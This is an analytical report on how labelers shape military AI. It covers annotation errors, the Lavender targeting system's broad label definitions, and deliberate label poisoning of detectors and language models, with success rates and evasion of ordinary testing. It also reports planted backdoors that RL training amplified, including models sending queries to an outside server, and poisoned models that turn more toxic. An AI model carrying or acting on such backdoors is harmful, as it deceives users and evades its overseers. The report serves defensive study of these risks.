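Tolerance of missing labels also has limits. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) quotes a street-scene experiment in which removing boxes at random lowered a detector's precision from 0.629 to 0.593 when a quarter were missing, and to 0.518, a fall of 18%, when half were. The loss in the aerial images, up to 2 points from 15.8, is at most 13%, so the two results are fairly close.

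Penquitt and colleagues found that missing objects are also the most common real error. In the four photograph collections they checked, the number of objects missing from the original labels was 8% to 57% of the number labeled, while 0.1% to 2.6% of the labels had the wrong class. None of the collections contains overhead imagery. If the pattern holds for overhead imagery, detectors tolerate the most common error fairly well when it is random. KITTI's omissions were not random, and RT-DETR's score collapsed on the more complete labels. A rule that makes every labeler skip the same kind of object can therefore do more damage than many individual oversights.

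### Who counted as an operative in Lavender's training data?

A loose definition in training data may already have affected who was bombed. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported on an Israeli system of that name for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army relied on it almost completely to find junior ones.

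Lavender depends on labeled examples in much the same way as an imagery model, although it isn't one. According to the officers, it uses surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool that the organization believes is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The tool uses "positive unlabeled learning". Its labeled examples are people whom the military already suspects, and everybody else is unlabeled. The algorithm looks for features that the suspects share and then searches for them in the general population, so its results depend on who counts as a suspect.

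One of Abraham's sources had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. In the AI Incident Database's copy of *‘Lavender’*, this source says the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defense workers, as well as employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source does not consider militants. The source was also concerned that training the system on the communication habits of civilian staff made it more likely to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

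A senior officer, called B. in the article, described the same problem arising after training. B. said the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and the system then produced police officers and civil defense workers as targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked at a lower threshold. By B.'s account, then, the army loosened both settings in the armed-figure example, the meaning of the label and the level of the alert.

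The army approved the system after checking several hundred of its selections by hand and finding 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because the 90% figure depends on how the checkers defined affiliation with Hamas. If their definition included civil defense workers, they would have counted the selection of one as correct.

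The Israeli military rejects the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said in practice the check often took about 20 seconds and only confirmed that the target was male.

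The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The claim about the training data is less certain because it rests mainly on one unnamed person, and outsiders can't inspect the data. The people who applied the loose definition also seem to have been military staff rather than contractors, so the case is evidence about the effect of definitions rather than of outside labelers.

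It is also unclear how much of the harm a stricter definition would have prevented. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the main danger was speed and scale rather than machine error. If so, better labels would have changed who was on the list, but not the decision to bomb suspected junior militants in their homes.

### Deliberate mislabeling

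Experiments with random label errors are a poor guide to sabotage, because a saboteur chooses which labels to change. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) used CIFAR-10, a public set with 50,000 small training images in ten everyday classes. They changed 1,000 chosen labels, or 2%, and left the images untouched. When they added a chosen visual signal to test images, a model trained on those labels gave the answer they wanted 99.4% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, a drop that ordinary testing could easily miss.

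This result was close to the best case for the attacker. With the same number of changed labels, success fell to 48% on a different type of network and to 21% with a signal of only three altered pixels. Success also fell when the attacker knew only part of the training data.

A military labeler would be in a much weaker position than Jha and colleagues, who could choose among all 50,000 labels. One labeler in a small team might well supply more than 2% of the labels, but would have to work on whatever items arrive. A supervisor or engineer with access to the finished labels could choose among all of them. The CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and the task was to assign one class to each whole image. A detector has to find and classify many objects in a much larger scene. So it is unclear whether altering 2% of the labels would be anywhere near enough, and an audit of the finished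 labels could reduce the effect further.

One public test used military detection data, but it altered the images as well as the labels. Liezenga and colleagues used the 1,456 images of MilCivVeh to try to make detectors mistake other vehicles for military trucks whenever a printed patch was in view. With 20% of the training images altered, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 30% altered, the best success rates were 29% on one detector and 39% on another.

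Success reached 52% with 40% of the images altered, but by then the detector was visibly worse at its ordinary work, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had dropped from 94.2 to 71.5. The detectors also often mistook vehicles for military trucks when no patch was present, so some of the apparent successes probably came from training on so many wrong labels rather than from the patch.

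MilCivVeh is a poor substitute for drone or satellite imagery because it is small and its vehicles fill much of each image. Liezenga and colleagues say that the large, representative military data sets needed for a better test are not available. There seems to be no public test that changes only the labels of military detection data.

They also expect that extensive testing would expose cruder sabotage, such as making a detector fail on an entire class. This is reasonable if different people label the test images.

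## How far do labelers' choices shape how a language model behaves?

As a group, labelers can change a language model's behavior a great deal, but a single labeler usually has little effect on a broad tendency such as caution. A small minority of dishonest labelers has more effect on questions that divide honest labelers almost evenly, and in narrow situations for which honest labelers have provided no examples. Most of the evidence comes from commercial and research models, because developers of military models say little about their labelers.

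### What 40 contractors changed

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 using answers and rankings from 40 contractors. The model is old, but its developers described their labelers in unusual detail. The contractors' work had a large effect. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The training also affected the model's behavior well beyond the labeled examples. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could often follow instructions in other languages.

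The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a screening task. Even so, contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether InstructGPT had merely learned its labelers' personal tastes. They first hired new contractors, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. The researchers then split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the four training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers in the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

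So personal taste accounted for less than three points of accuracy, and the whole group shared most of the preferences the reward models learned. However, the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones. If all of them shared a bias, the reward models would have predicted it just as well in the fifth group, and neither test would have revealed it.

The instructions given to labelers also affected the model's behavior. During training, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first, even when a user asked for something harmful. It prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The resulting model mostly followed users' instructions, and when asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

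### When can a minority reverse a preference?

In the earlier example of the truck parked near a checkpoint, answer A advises identifying the driver first and answer B advises immediate force. If honest labelers prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.41 in favor of caution.

Now suppose that a fraction f of the labels comes from people who always pick the forceful answer. They might be saboteurs, or they might sincerely like decisive answers. If honest labelers choose caution with probability p, the cautious answer wins a share (1 − f)p of all the comparisons, and the gap becomes

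r(A) − r(B) = ln[(1 − f)p / (1 − (1 − f)p)]

When f is 10%, the cautious share falls from 60% to 54% and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.16. If p is the original cautious share, the preference reverses when f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), because the cautious share is then below one half.

| Honest labelers who prefer caution | Reward gap, honest labels only | Gap if 10% of labels are always forceful | Forceful share that reverses the preference |
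|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.73 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.45 | 44.4% |

Close calls are therefore the easiest to reverse. If 40 labelers share the work equally, reversing the 60% preference takes seven of them, and reversing the 90% one takes 18. Smaller teams are more vulnerable because each member supplies a larger share of the labels. If only five people hold the clearance to rank answers on a classified topic, each supplies 20% of the labels and can reverse a close call alone.

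It isn't clear how common such close calls are. Two honest labelers who each choose caution 60% of the time agree only 52% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study in which labelers compared summaries, reports that they agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the most difficult comparisons, and about 85% of the time in the best case. So most of those comparisons were probably less close than 60–40, although the study left out cases where someone had no preference. Questions about the use of force may well divide people more than summaries do.

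Reinforcement learning can turn a small reward gap into a strong habit. The training that Ouyang and colleagues describe maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible model under this rule multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. With only honest labels, the trained model is about 58 times as likely to write the cautious answer as the forceful one. With 10% forceful labels, it is only 5 times as likely, and with 20%, it is about twice as likely to write the forceful answer. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the actual odds would be less extreme, but a narrow majority among labelers can still produce a much larger majority in the model's answers.

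### Labelers who misreport their preferences

The forceful labelers in this example have a fixed habit, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues study labelers who plan ahead and choose whatever answers will pull the final model toward their own views. In their setting, each of k labelers compares a fixed set of n pairs of answers. A labeler's true preference is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and a labeler can choose honestly or as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the model that gives the labelers the highest average satisfaction. A training method is "strategyproof" if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

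One of their proofs uses an example with two labelers and two features, which we can call speed and caution. The first labeler cares only about speed and the second only about caution. Plan A scores 1/2 on both features, while plan B scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on caution. If both labelers are honest, plan A wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike caution as much as the second likes it, the two caution weights cancel and plan B wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first labeler gains 1/4 by lying, and the second loses 1/2.

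The damage can be far worse with more labelers. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine most closely is designed for labelers with different preferences, and it seeks to maximize their total reported satisfaction. One extreme report can therefore outweigh many mild ones. In the worst case, k − 1 of the k labelers mildly favor the same answer, and the last one feigns a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. The method then selects an answer that is worth almost nothing to any of them, including the labeler who lied.

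This example is extreme because it requires the honest labelers to have very weak preferences. The more usual method, which OpenAI used, pools everyone's choices into one reward model. With that method, a labeler's influence depends mostly on their share of the labels, as in the checkpoint example.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labelers no incentive to lie, can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of labelers. With 40 labelers, that is 2.5%.

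The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer, and each voter becomes a labeler whose weights reproduce the voter's ranking. A strategyproof training method, meaning one that never rewards lying, would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favorite always wins.

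So the training method must either follow one labeler's preferences or be limited to two answers. If it follows one labeler, it may select that person's favorite answer, which the others consider worthless, over one that all k labelers like almost as much. Average satisfaction is then about 1/k of what it could have been. Limiting the method to two answers is no better, since both may be nearly worthless to everyone. A version of the theorem for voting rules that involve chance extends the result to randomized methods.

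Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding assumptions and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates each labeler's weights and takes the median, not the average, for each feature. Suppose five labelers give caution weights of 1, 1, 2, 2 and −20. The average is −2.8, so one person would turn the model against caution. The median is 1, and would stay at 1 even if the last labeler reported −2,000. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method then picks the model that does best under the least favorable weights that still fit the data.

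The main assumption is that developers can give the model any combination of features within fixed limits, so the possible combinations form a box, or "hyperrectangle". In the best model, every feature is then at one of its limits, and the sign of the labelers' median weight on that feature determines which one. A labeler who likes caution can't change a negative median by claiming to like caution more, because their weight is already positive.

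Honesty is only approximately a labeler's best strategy, because the method estimates the weights from a limited number of choices. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of choices. The guarantee also requires each labeler's comparisons to cover the whole range of behavior the model might adopt.

The box fits military advice poorly because identifying a driver takes time, so a model often can't become more cautious without also recommending something slower. The median also doesn't protect against a bias that most labelers share. The paper consists of theorems and doesn't test the median rule on a language model.

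### Measured effects of deliberate mislabeling

Researchers experimenting on language models have mostly studied hidden behaviors, which appear only when a request contains a certain phrase. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered preference data for 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they altered 3% of the data to make the models mention a chosen brand or political topic. Mentions increased by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to the altered data.

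In a second set, they altered 5% of the data to make answers worse in one respect, which they scored with a separate reward model. When the trigger phrase was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, instruction-following by 15 to 48, truthfulness by 2 to 20, and honesty by at most 12. Without the phrase, two of the models scored about 63 for helpfulness and 71 for truthfulness. The models' scores without the phrase were typically within 2% of those of models trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change.

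Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose linearly with that share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of altered data can substantially change a model, but their fitted line for Llama 3 8B and one brand suggests a milder effect. Each additional percentage point multiplied the mentions by about four, so altering 0.1% of the data would raise them by only about 15%, from a starting rate of less than one answer in a thousand.

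If 40 labelers share the work equally, one or two people produce 3% to 5% of the data. But the researchers also edited requests, and sometimes answers, which a labeler who only ranks answers can't do. Other results are weaker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on preference data, 10% of which had been altered. The models learned to assign higher probability to the attackers' preferred answers, but this carried over only partly to the text they generated.

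Whether someone can plant a hidden behavior in a model may depend on the number of altered documents rather than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The attack failed with 100 altered documents, but 250 were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

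Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model is trained on examples written by labelers. The hidden behavior in this case was complying with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of altered examples. They point out that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply such data, but add that the feasibility of this has not been well studied.

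This seems to contradict the checkpoint example, where the share of labels decides the outcome. The likely explanation is that honest labelers also rank answers about trucks at checkpoints, and their choices counteract the forceful ones. Hardly any honest example contains the attacker's phrase, so extra clean data does little to counteract the hidden behavior. A large workforce therefore dilutes one person's influence on the model's general caution, but may not dilute a behavior confined to rare requests.

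The rare requests can also come from a particular group of people. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added toxic examples in African American Vernacular English to the instruction data of two small Llama models. When these examples made up only 1% of the data, the smaller model's answers to requests in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to requests in standard American English changed comparatively little. A test that averaged over all users would understate the harm to the affected group.

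### Do guidelines, filters and later training limit the damage?

Developers can reply that written guidelines matter much more than any individual labeler, and for broad dispositions this seems right. InstructGPT's willingness to follow harmful instructions is one example, and refusals are probably another. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tests 31 public and 3 military models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Outright refusal rates reached 98.2%, and deflection rates reached 21.3%. Company policy is a much more plausible cause of a 98% refusal rate than the reluctance of a few labelers.

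Guidelines can reverse a preference even when every labeler is honest. In the checkpoint example, if a new instruction to reward decisive answers changed a quarter of the cautious choices, the cautious share would fall from 60% to 45%. But guidelines don't settle every comparison, and OpenAI's contractors disagreed more than a quarter of the time despite detailed instructions. Individual judgment matters most in the cases the instructions leave open.

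Filtering works better against careless labels than against biased ones, because a labeler who always favors force produces consistent data. The developer could look for labelers who often disagree with their colleagues, but when honest labelers split 60–40 against force, two of them agree 52% of the time, and the biased labeler agrees with an honest one 40% of the time. Telling the two apart takes dozens of close calls labeled by more than one person, and OpenAI had most comparisons labeled only once. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports that leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement did not help. Software that searches the finished preference data for patterns may do better.

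Later training may weaken a behavior that a bad labeler put in, but it is unclear whether it removes it. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text, a hidden behavior gradually weakened. They did not test whether such behaviors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

Later training can also strengthen a planted behavior. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, that made them send questions to an outside server. At first the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning on clean data, they did it for 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training, and for 13% to 30% of unfamiliar ones. The attackers' server returned correct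 answers, so the models earned a higher reward when they used it.

This result has limits. Reinforcement learning did not amplify the habit when the researchers planted it with a lower share of altered examples (2%). In another test, the server's replies also promoted a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B's mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the promotion. The attack also needs a server that stays online throughout training and a model with internet access, which is much more than a labeler controls.

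Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. If the labelers who write the instruction data and those who rank the answers share a bias, the reward model will probably favor that bias, and later training would reinforce it. This can happen without an attacker. Lai and colleagues mention OpenAI's "goblin" episode of 2026, in which the company traced a problem in a deployed model's behavior to a reward signal. The problem had escaped notice until a leak drew public attention to it.

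### What do developers disclose about military models?

Scale AI built Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for American national security staff, partly so that it would refuse fewer questions about warfare. Dan Tadross of Scale AI said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that commercial models refused too many. He said an officer who gets the answer "seek a diplomatic solution" in the middle of an exercise will slam the laptop closed.

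The company fine-tuned the model on written examples and then used human feedback to adjust its tone. Tadross said that people looked at a response and supplied the one they would have preferred, and that the team built many of the examples from the intelligence community's style guides. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) adds that the training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

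Neither account describes who wrote or judged the examples, how many people did this work, or how their guidelines treated force and restraint. Scale AI's description of Defense Llama also deserves some caution. Experts criticized an advertisement in which Defense Llama answered a question about blowing up a building, and the company then told The Intercept (2024) that its marketing was not meant to represent the product's capabilities accurately.

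The missing details matter because "seek a diplomatic solution" evades the question when an officer asks which munition would destroy a bunker, but may be the best answer available when the officer asks how to respond to a border incident. Many of these judgments would be close calls, so labelers who learn to mark down evasive replies could easily mark down some good advice too. The model would then become more forceful as well as more responsive.

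Other military models have had little human labeling of their own. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) used 1.6 million records to adapt an open model from OpenAI. Language models wrote the questions and answers from military documents, and another model approved, corrected or rejected them. Three Army officers checked most of the military test questions, but not the training data. When AI does the labeling this way, human influence on the model's disposition comes mainly from the people who wrote the source documents, wrote the AI labelers' instructions, or shaped OpenAI's original model.

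The original models already differ in how readily they recommend force. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offers two or three courses of action, and swapping the countries involved produced 66,473 questions. The researchers work for Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Scale AI's team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote and reviewed the scenarios.

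Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some bias by country and often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no correct answers, so escalation scores do not measure error. They recommend more fine-tuning for national security uses, a service that Scale AI sells.

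These differences are weak evidence of labelers' influence, because the companies also used different training text, guidelines and methods, any of which could make a model more escalatory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was not among the most escalatory, although it came from the same company as the 8-billion version and probably had much the same labels. The seven models date from 2024 and do not include Defense Llama.

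No public study traces a military model's disposition to its labelers. A developer could test the link directly and fairly simply by having two groups, such as combat veterans and diplomats, rank the same answers under the same guidelines. The developer would then train a copy of one model on each group's rankings and run both copies through a benchmark like this one. Adding a few labelers who always choose force would show how closely a real model follows the arithmetic in the checkpoint example.

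## What vetting do labelers receive, and should they know who the customer is?

Vetting depends on what labelers will see, not on how much their labels can change a model. Anyone who labels a Secret image needs a background investigation, but someone who ranks thousands of answers for a commercial language model may need only an account on a gig-work platform, even if the model later runs on a Secret network. Customers and platforms decide whether labelers learn whom they are working for, and many workers object to not being told.

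### Four levels of vetting

| Level | Whom it covers | What the check is about |
|---|---|---|
| Platform account | Gig workers who label unrestricted data | Mostly skill and language; the platform decides |
| Nationality check | People who would receive export-controlled technical data | Citizenship or permanent residence |
| Controlled unclassified information | Companies that handle such information for the Pentagon | Mostly computer security, with some screening of staff |
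| Secret or Top Secret clearance | Employees who need classified information for a contract | Loyalty, foreign ties, finances, honesty and conduct |

Platforms set their own entry requirements for unrestricted work. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes Mindrift, which recruits freelance "AI tutors" to improve language models' answers. Mindrift normally asks applicants for a CV and their language proficiency, and one Nigerian worker spent nearly three months on its tests. The reporters found that people who followed a personal referral link got a different sign-up form, though Mindrift says it assesses all applicants the same way. Platforms may therefore test gig workers' work more than they check their identity or motives.

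Export controls add a check on nationality by restricting the sharing of technical data about weapons and other listed military items with foreign persons, even inside the United States. The eCFR definition of technical data includes photographs, plans and instructions needed to develop or operate such an item. An ordinary satellite picture of a truck probably doesn't qualify, but the labeling guidelines for a targeting system might. Permanent residents generally count as US persons under these controls, so Enabled Intelligence's policy of employing only citizens is stricter, though neither test assesses character or skill.

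Controlled unclassified information is material that the government protects by law or policy but does not classify. Companies that handle it for the Pentagon are subject to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. SecurityWeek reports that Level 2 has 110 requirements, taken from a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard, and that Level 3 adds 24. Most of these requirements concern computers and networks, but one requires companies to screen people before giving them access to systems that hold controlled information. Companies have a lot of freedom in how they do this screening.

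The program is still being phased in. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) wrote in April that contracting officers would begin requiring outside assessments for Level 2 on November 10, 2026. However, SecurityMetrics, which sells compliance services, says this phase was paused as of July, so it is unclear whether the phase has begun.

The National Industrial Security Program, the federal rules for companies that handle classified information, governs clearances. Under the rules on eCFR, employees must have a favorable government decision, a need to know the information for their work, and a signed nondisclosure agreement to see classified information. Confidential and Secret information require the same tier of investigation, while Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information require a higher one. The rules also require the company to have a clearance first, even if it is a prime contractor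 and only its subcontractors will see classified material.

The government can grant temporary eligibility, usually for up to a year, before it completes an investigation. This could matter to a company growing as fast as Enabled Intelligence did in late 2025, though it is not known whether Enabled Intelligence used temporary clearances.

Foreign citizens can get limited access to classified information only in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, they can't see Top Secret or intelligence information. A Somali refugee in Kenya with the skills a contract needs might therefore still be barred from transcribing an intercepted phone call.

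The rules also tend to keep cleared teams small. Companies must request clearances for the minimum number of employees they need to work efficiently, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". Small teams help protect secrets because fewer people can leak them, but they put the labels at greater risk because each member has more influence over them. The customer could presumably justify more clearances by writing a contract that requires several people to label each item.

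### Does a clearance make labels more reliable?

Officials called adjudicators apply 13 guidelines when deciding whether to grant clearances. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, which Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND, summarizes the guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, debts, drug and alcohol use, criminal conduct, and the handling of protected information, among other things. Adjudicators weigh a person's whole record and resolve doubts in favor of national security.

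None of the clearance guidelines covers whether a person can tell a cargo truck from a missile launcher. They often mention "judgment", but they mean personal judgment, such as whether someone drinks on the job or gambles away their income. A clearance is mainly evidence that a person will keep secrets and resist pressure to reveal them, and much weaker evidence that their labels are correct.

Vetting should still exclude some would-be saboteurs and perhaps some careless workers. The allegiance guideline covers sabotage, and the guideline on information technology covers unauthorized changes to data. A history of ignoring security rules also counts against an applicant, and someone with that history might ignore labeling guidelines too.

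Vetting does little about sincere bias. In the checkpoint example, labels that always favor force have the same effect whether they come from foreign agents or from loyal veterans who think force is usually right. A background investigation might catch the agents, but investigators would have no reason to exclude the veterans.

Requiring clearances could make some shared blind spots more likely. Close contact with foreign citizens can count against an applicant, although adjudicators can accept ties that pose little risk, so a cleared team may have few members who grew up where the images or recordings come from. A former manager of Appen's Somali teams, called Will in the Pulitzer Center's article, remembered trying to standardize the spelling of a language with many dialects when the only dictionary the team could find was from Italian to Somali. The people best able to check transcripts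 in such a language may be among the least likely to get a clearance.

Cleared companies have duties after they hire someone. eCFR's *Procedures* requires them to run an insider-threat program under a senior official and inspect their own security at least once a year. One employee may hold several of the security posts, which is likely at a small annotation contractor. eCFR's *Reporting requirements* also requires companies to report signs that an insider may endanger classified information or cleared staff.

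These duties fit label poisoning awkwardly because they focus on classified information, and a labeler can damage a model without leaking anything. The rules define an insider threat as including unwitting harm to national security, so sabotage by a cleared labeler would surely count once someone discovered it. But security officers may never see the labels. They could still use quality records, because the program must gather "relevant and available information" about possible threats, and a sudden change in one person's error rate seems relevant.

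Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* advertises data from "cleared human labelers" and cites the company's Top Secret facility clearance. A facility clearance makes the company eligible for classified work but doesn't mean every labeler is cleared. Scale AI does not say how many of its labelers are cleared or at what level.

GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* quotes Enabled Intelligence's chief executive, Peter Kant, describing a "rigorously trained and skilled workforce" that provides "precise, unbiased data labeling." This claim about the labels would need published error rates to support it, which Kant doesn't give, and no clearance could substitute for them.

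### New rules for training data

The main allied guidance on AI data security does more to protect labels from tampering than from the labelers themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it with the FBI, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and British and New Zealand agencies. NSA (2025) presents it as best practices and recommendations, so it does not bind contractors.

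The agencies recommend digital signatures for training data, including the human feedback used to train language models. Whoever revises the data should sign the change, and a database should keep a permanent record of it. This would stop someone from secretly altering finished labels. However, a labeler who deliberately picks the wrong class would sign that label like any other. The signature would later let investigators find everything else that person had labeled.

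The agencies also tell organizations to guard against insiders from the moment they take in the data. By then, an outside contractor's labelers have often finished their work. The agencies recommend checking data from outside suppliers on arrival and asking the supplier to certify that it contains no *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for sabotage could honestly certify this. The guidance's recommendations do not include background checks for labelers.

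The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover data poisoning and insider threats, and the Pentagon must then change its procurement rules so that contractors follow it.

This law does not clearly cover labelers. Its clause on insider threats covers risks "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which may not include a contractor's employees. Data poisoning appears in a separate clause on supply chains. The procurement rules would apply to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI systems. A company that labels data directly for the Pentagon probably qualifies as a developer, but a gig-work platform hired by another company probably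 doesn't.

The framework could also take years. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), in *CMMC for AI?*, point out that the law sets no deadline and requires only a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026. The existing cybersecurity certification began with the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final in autumn 2025. If the AI framework takes as long, it won't bind contractors until about 2031.

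Section 1512 of the same act is on a faster schedule. It requires a department-wide AI security policy that addresses data poisoning and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that the Pentagon also had to give Congress a review of its current practices and their gaps by August 31.

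### The unvetted workforce behind commercial models

Vetting every labeler at Scale AI and Enabled Intelligence would still leave out the people whose labels helped train the commercial language models the military uses. Those labels reach classified networks as part of a finished model. Scale AI uses both kinds of labeler. It offers the Pentagon cleared labelers and a platform that works with any company's model, and it also owns Outlier, a gig-work platform with more than 100,000 members.

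This commercial workforce is spread across the world. The Pulitzer Center's investigation of Mindrift collected 5,770 of the company's job postings from March to July 2025. The postings covered 62 countries, and only about 10% were for the United States. Many were near-duplicates, with only 238 different job titles among them. The postings don't show where the people who got work live or which models they helped to train, so there is no evidence linking a particular worker to a model that the Pentagon uses.

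The CMMC cybersecurity certification does little about this. Taft's *Are you CMMC Ready?* explains that the requirement excludes purchases of commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include an unmodified language model. Even if the model's developer needed the certification, people who rank ordinary chatbot answers don't handle controlled government information, so the requirement would not apply to the platform that hired them.

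A developer could reasonably reply that it is impractical to investigate a hundred thousand freelancers, many of whom work only a few hours. The checks probably wouldn't be worth the cost either, because most freelancers have little influence on a model's general behavior and a background check would miss the biases they share. Testing the finished model seems more practical. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes another section of the act that requires the Pentagon to have a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, including testing procedures and security requirements.

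Testing can miss a hidden behavior that appears only in rare situations, so the Pentagon could also ask developers to say who supplied their preference data, what guidelines the labelers followed, and how the results were checked. It may already have this authority. Section 1513 covers "data used in the development" of any AI system the department acquires, which seems to include the preference data behind a commercial model. But the law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI development, and developers are likely to object on those grounds.

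### Subcontractors, shared accounts and foreign owners

A careful prime contractor can still depend on labelers whom nobody has vetted. Morgan Lewis explains that the cybersecurity requirements apply to a subcontractor only if it processes, stores or transmits federal contract information or controlled unclassified information. A subcontractor that receives unrestricted images could therefore not be covered, even if its labels are used to train a military model.

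Outsiders usually can't see the whole chain of subcontractors. For Sequoia, Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* quotes a press release that names three partners "and others". The prime contractor can't arrange clearances for its subcontractors' employees, so each company has to submit its own requests.

On a gig-work platform, the account holder may not be the person doing the work. There seems to be no public case of a labeler using a shared account or a false identity to reach military data. But the platforms create a motive for sharing accounts, because someone whose own account gets no tasks can earn money through one that does. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, and a South African worker told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the same few people seemed to get most of the tasks.

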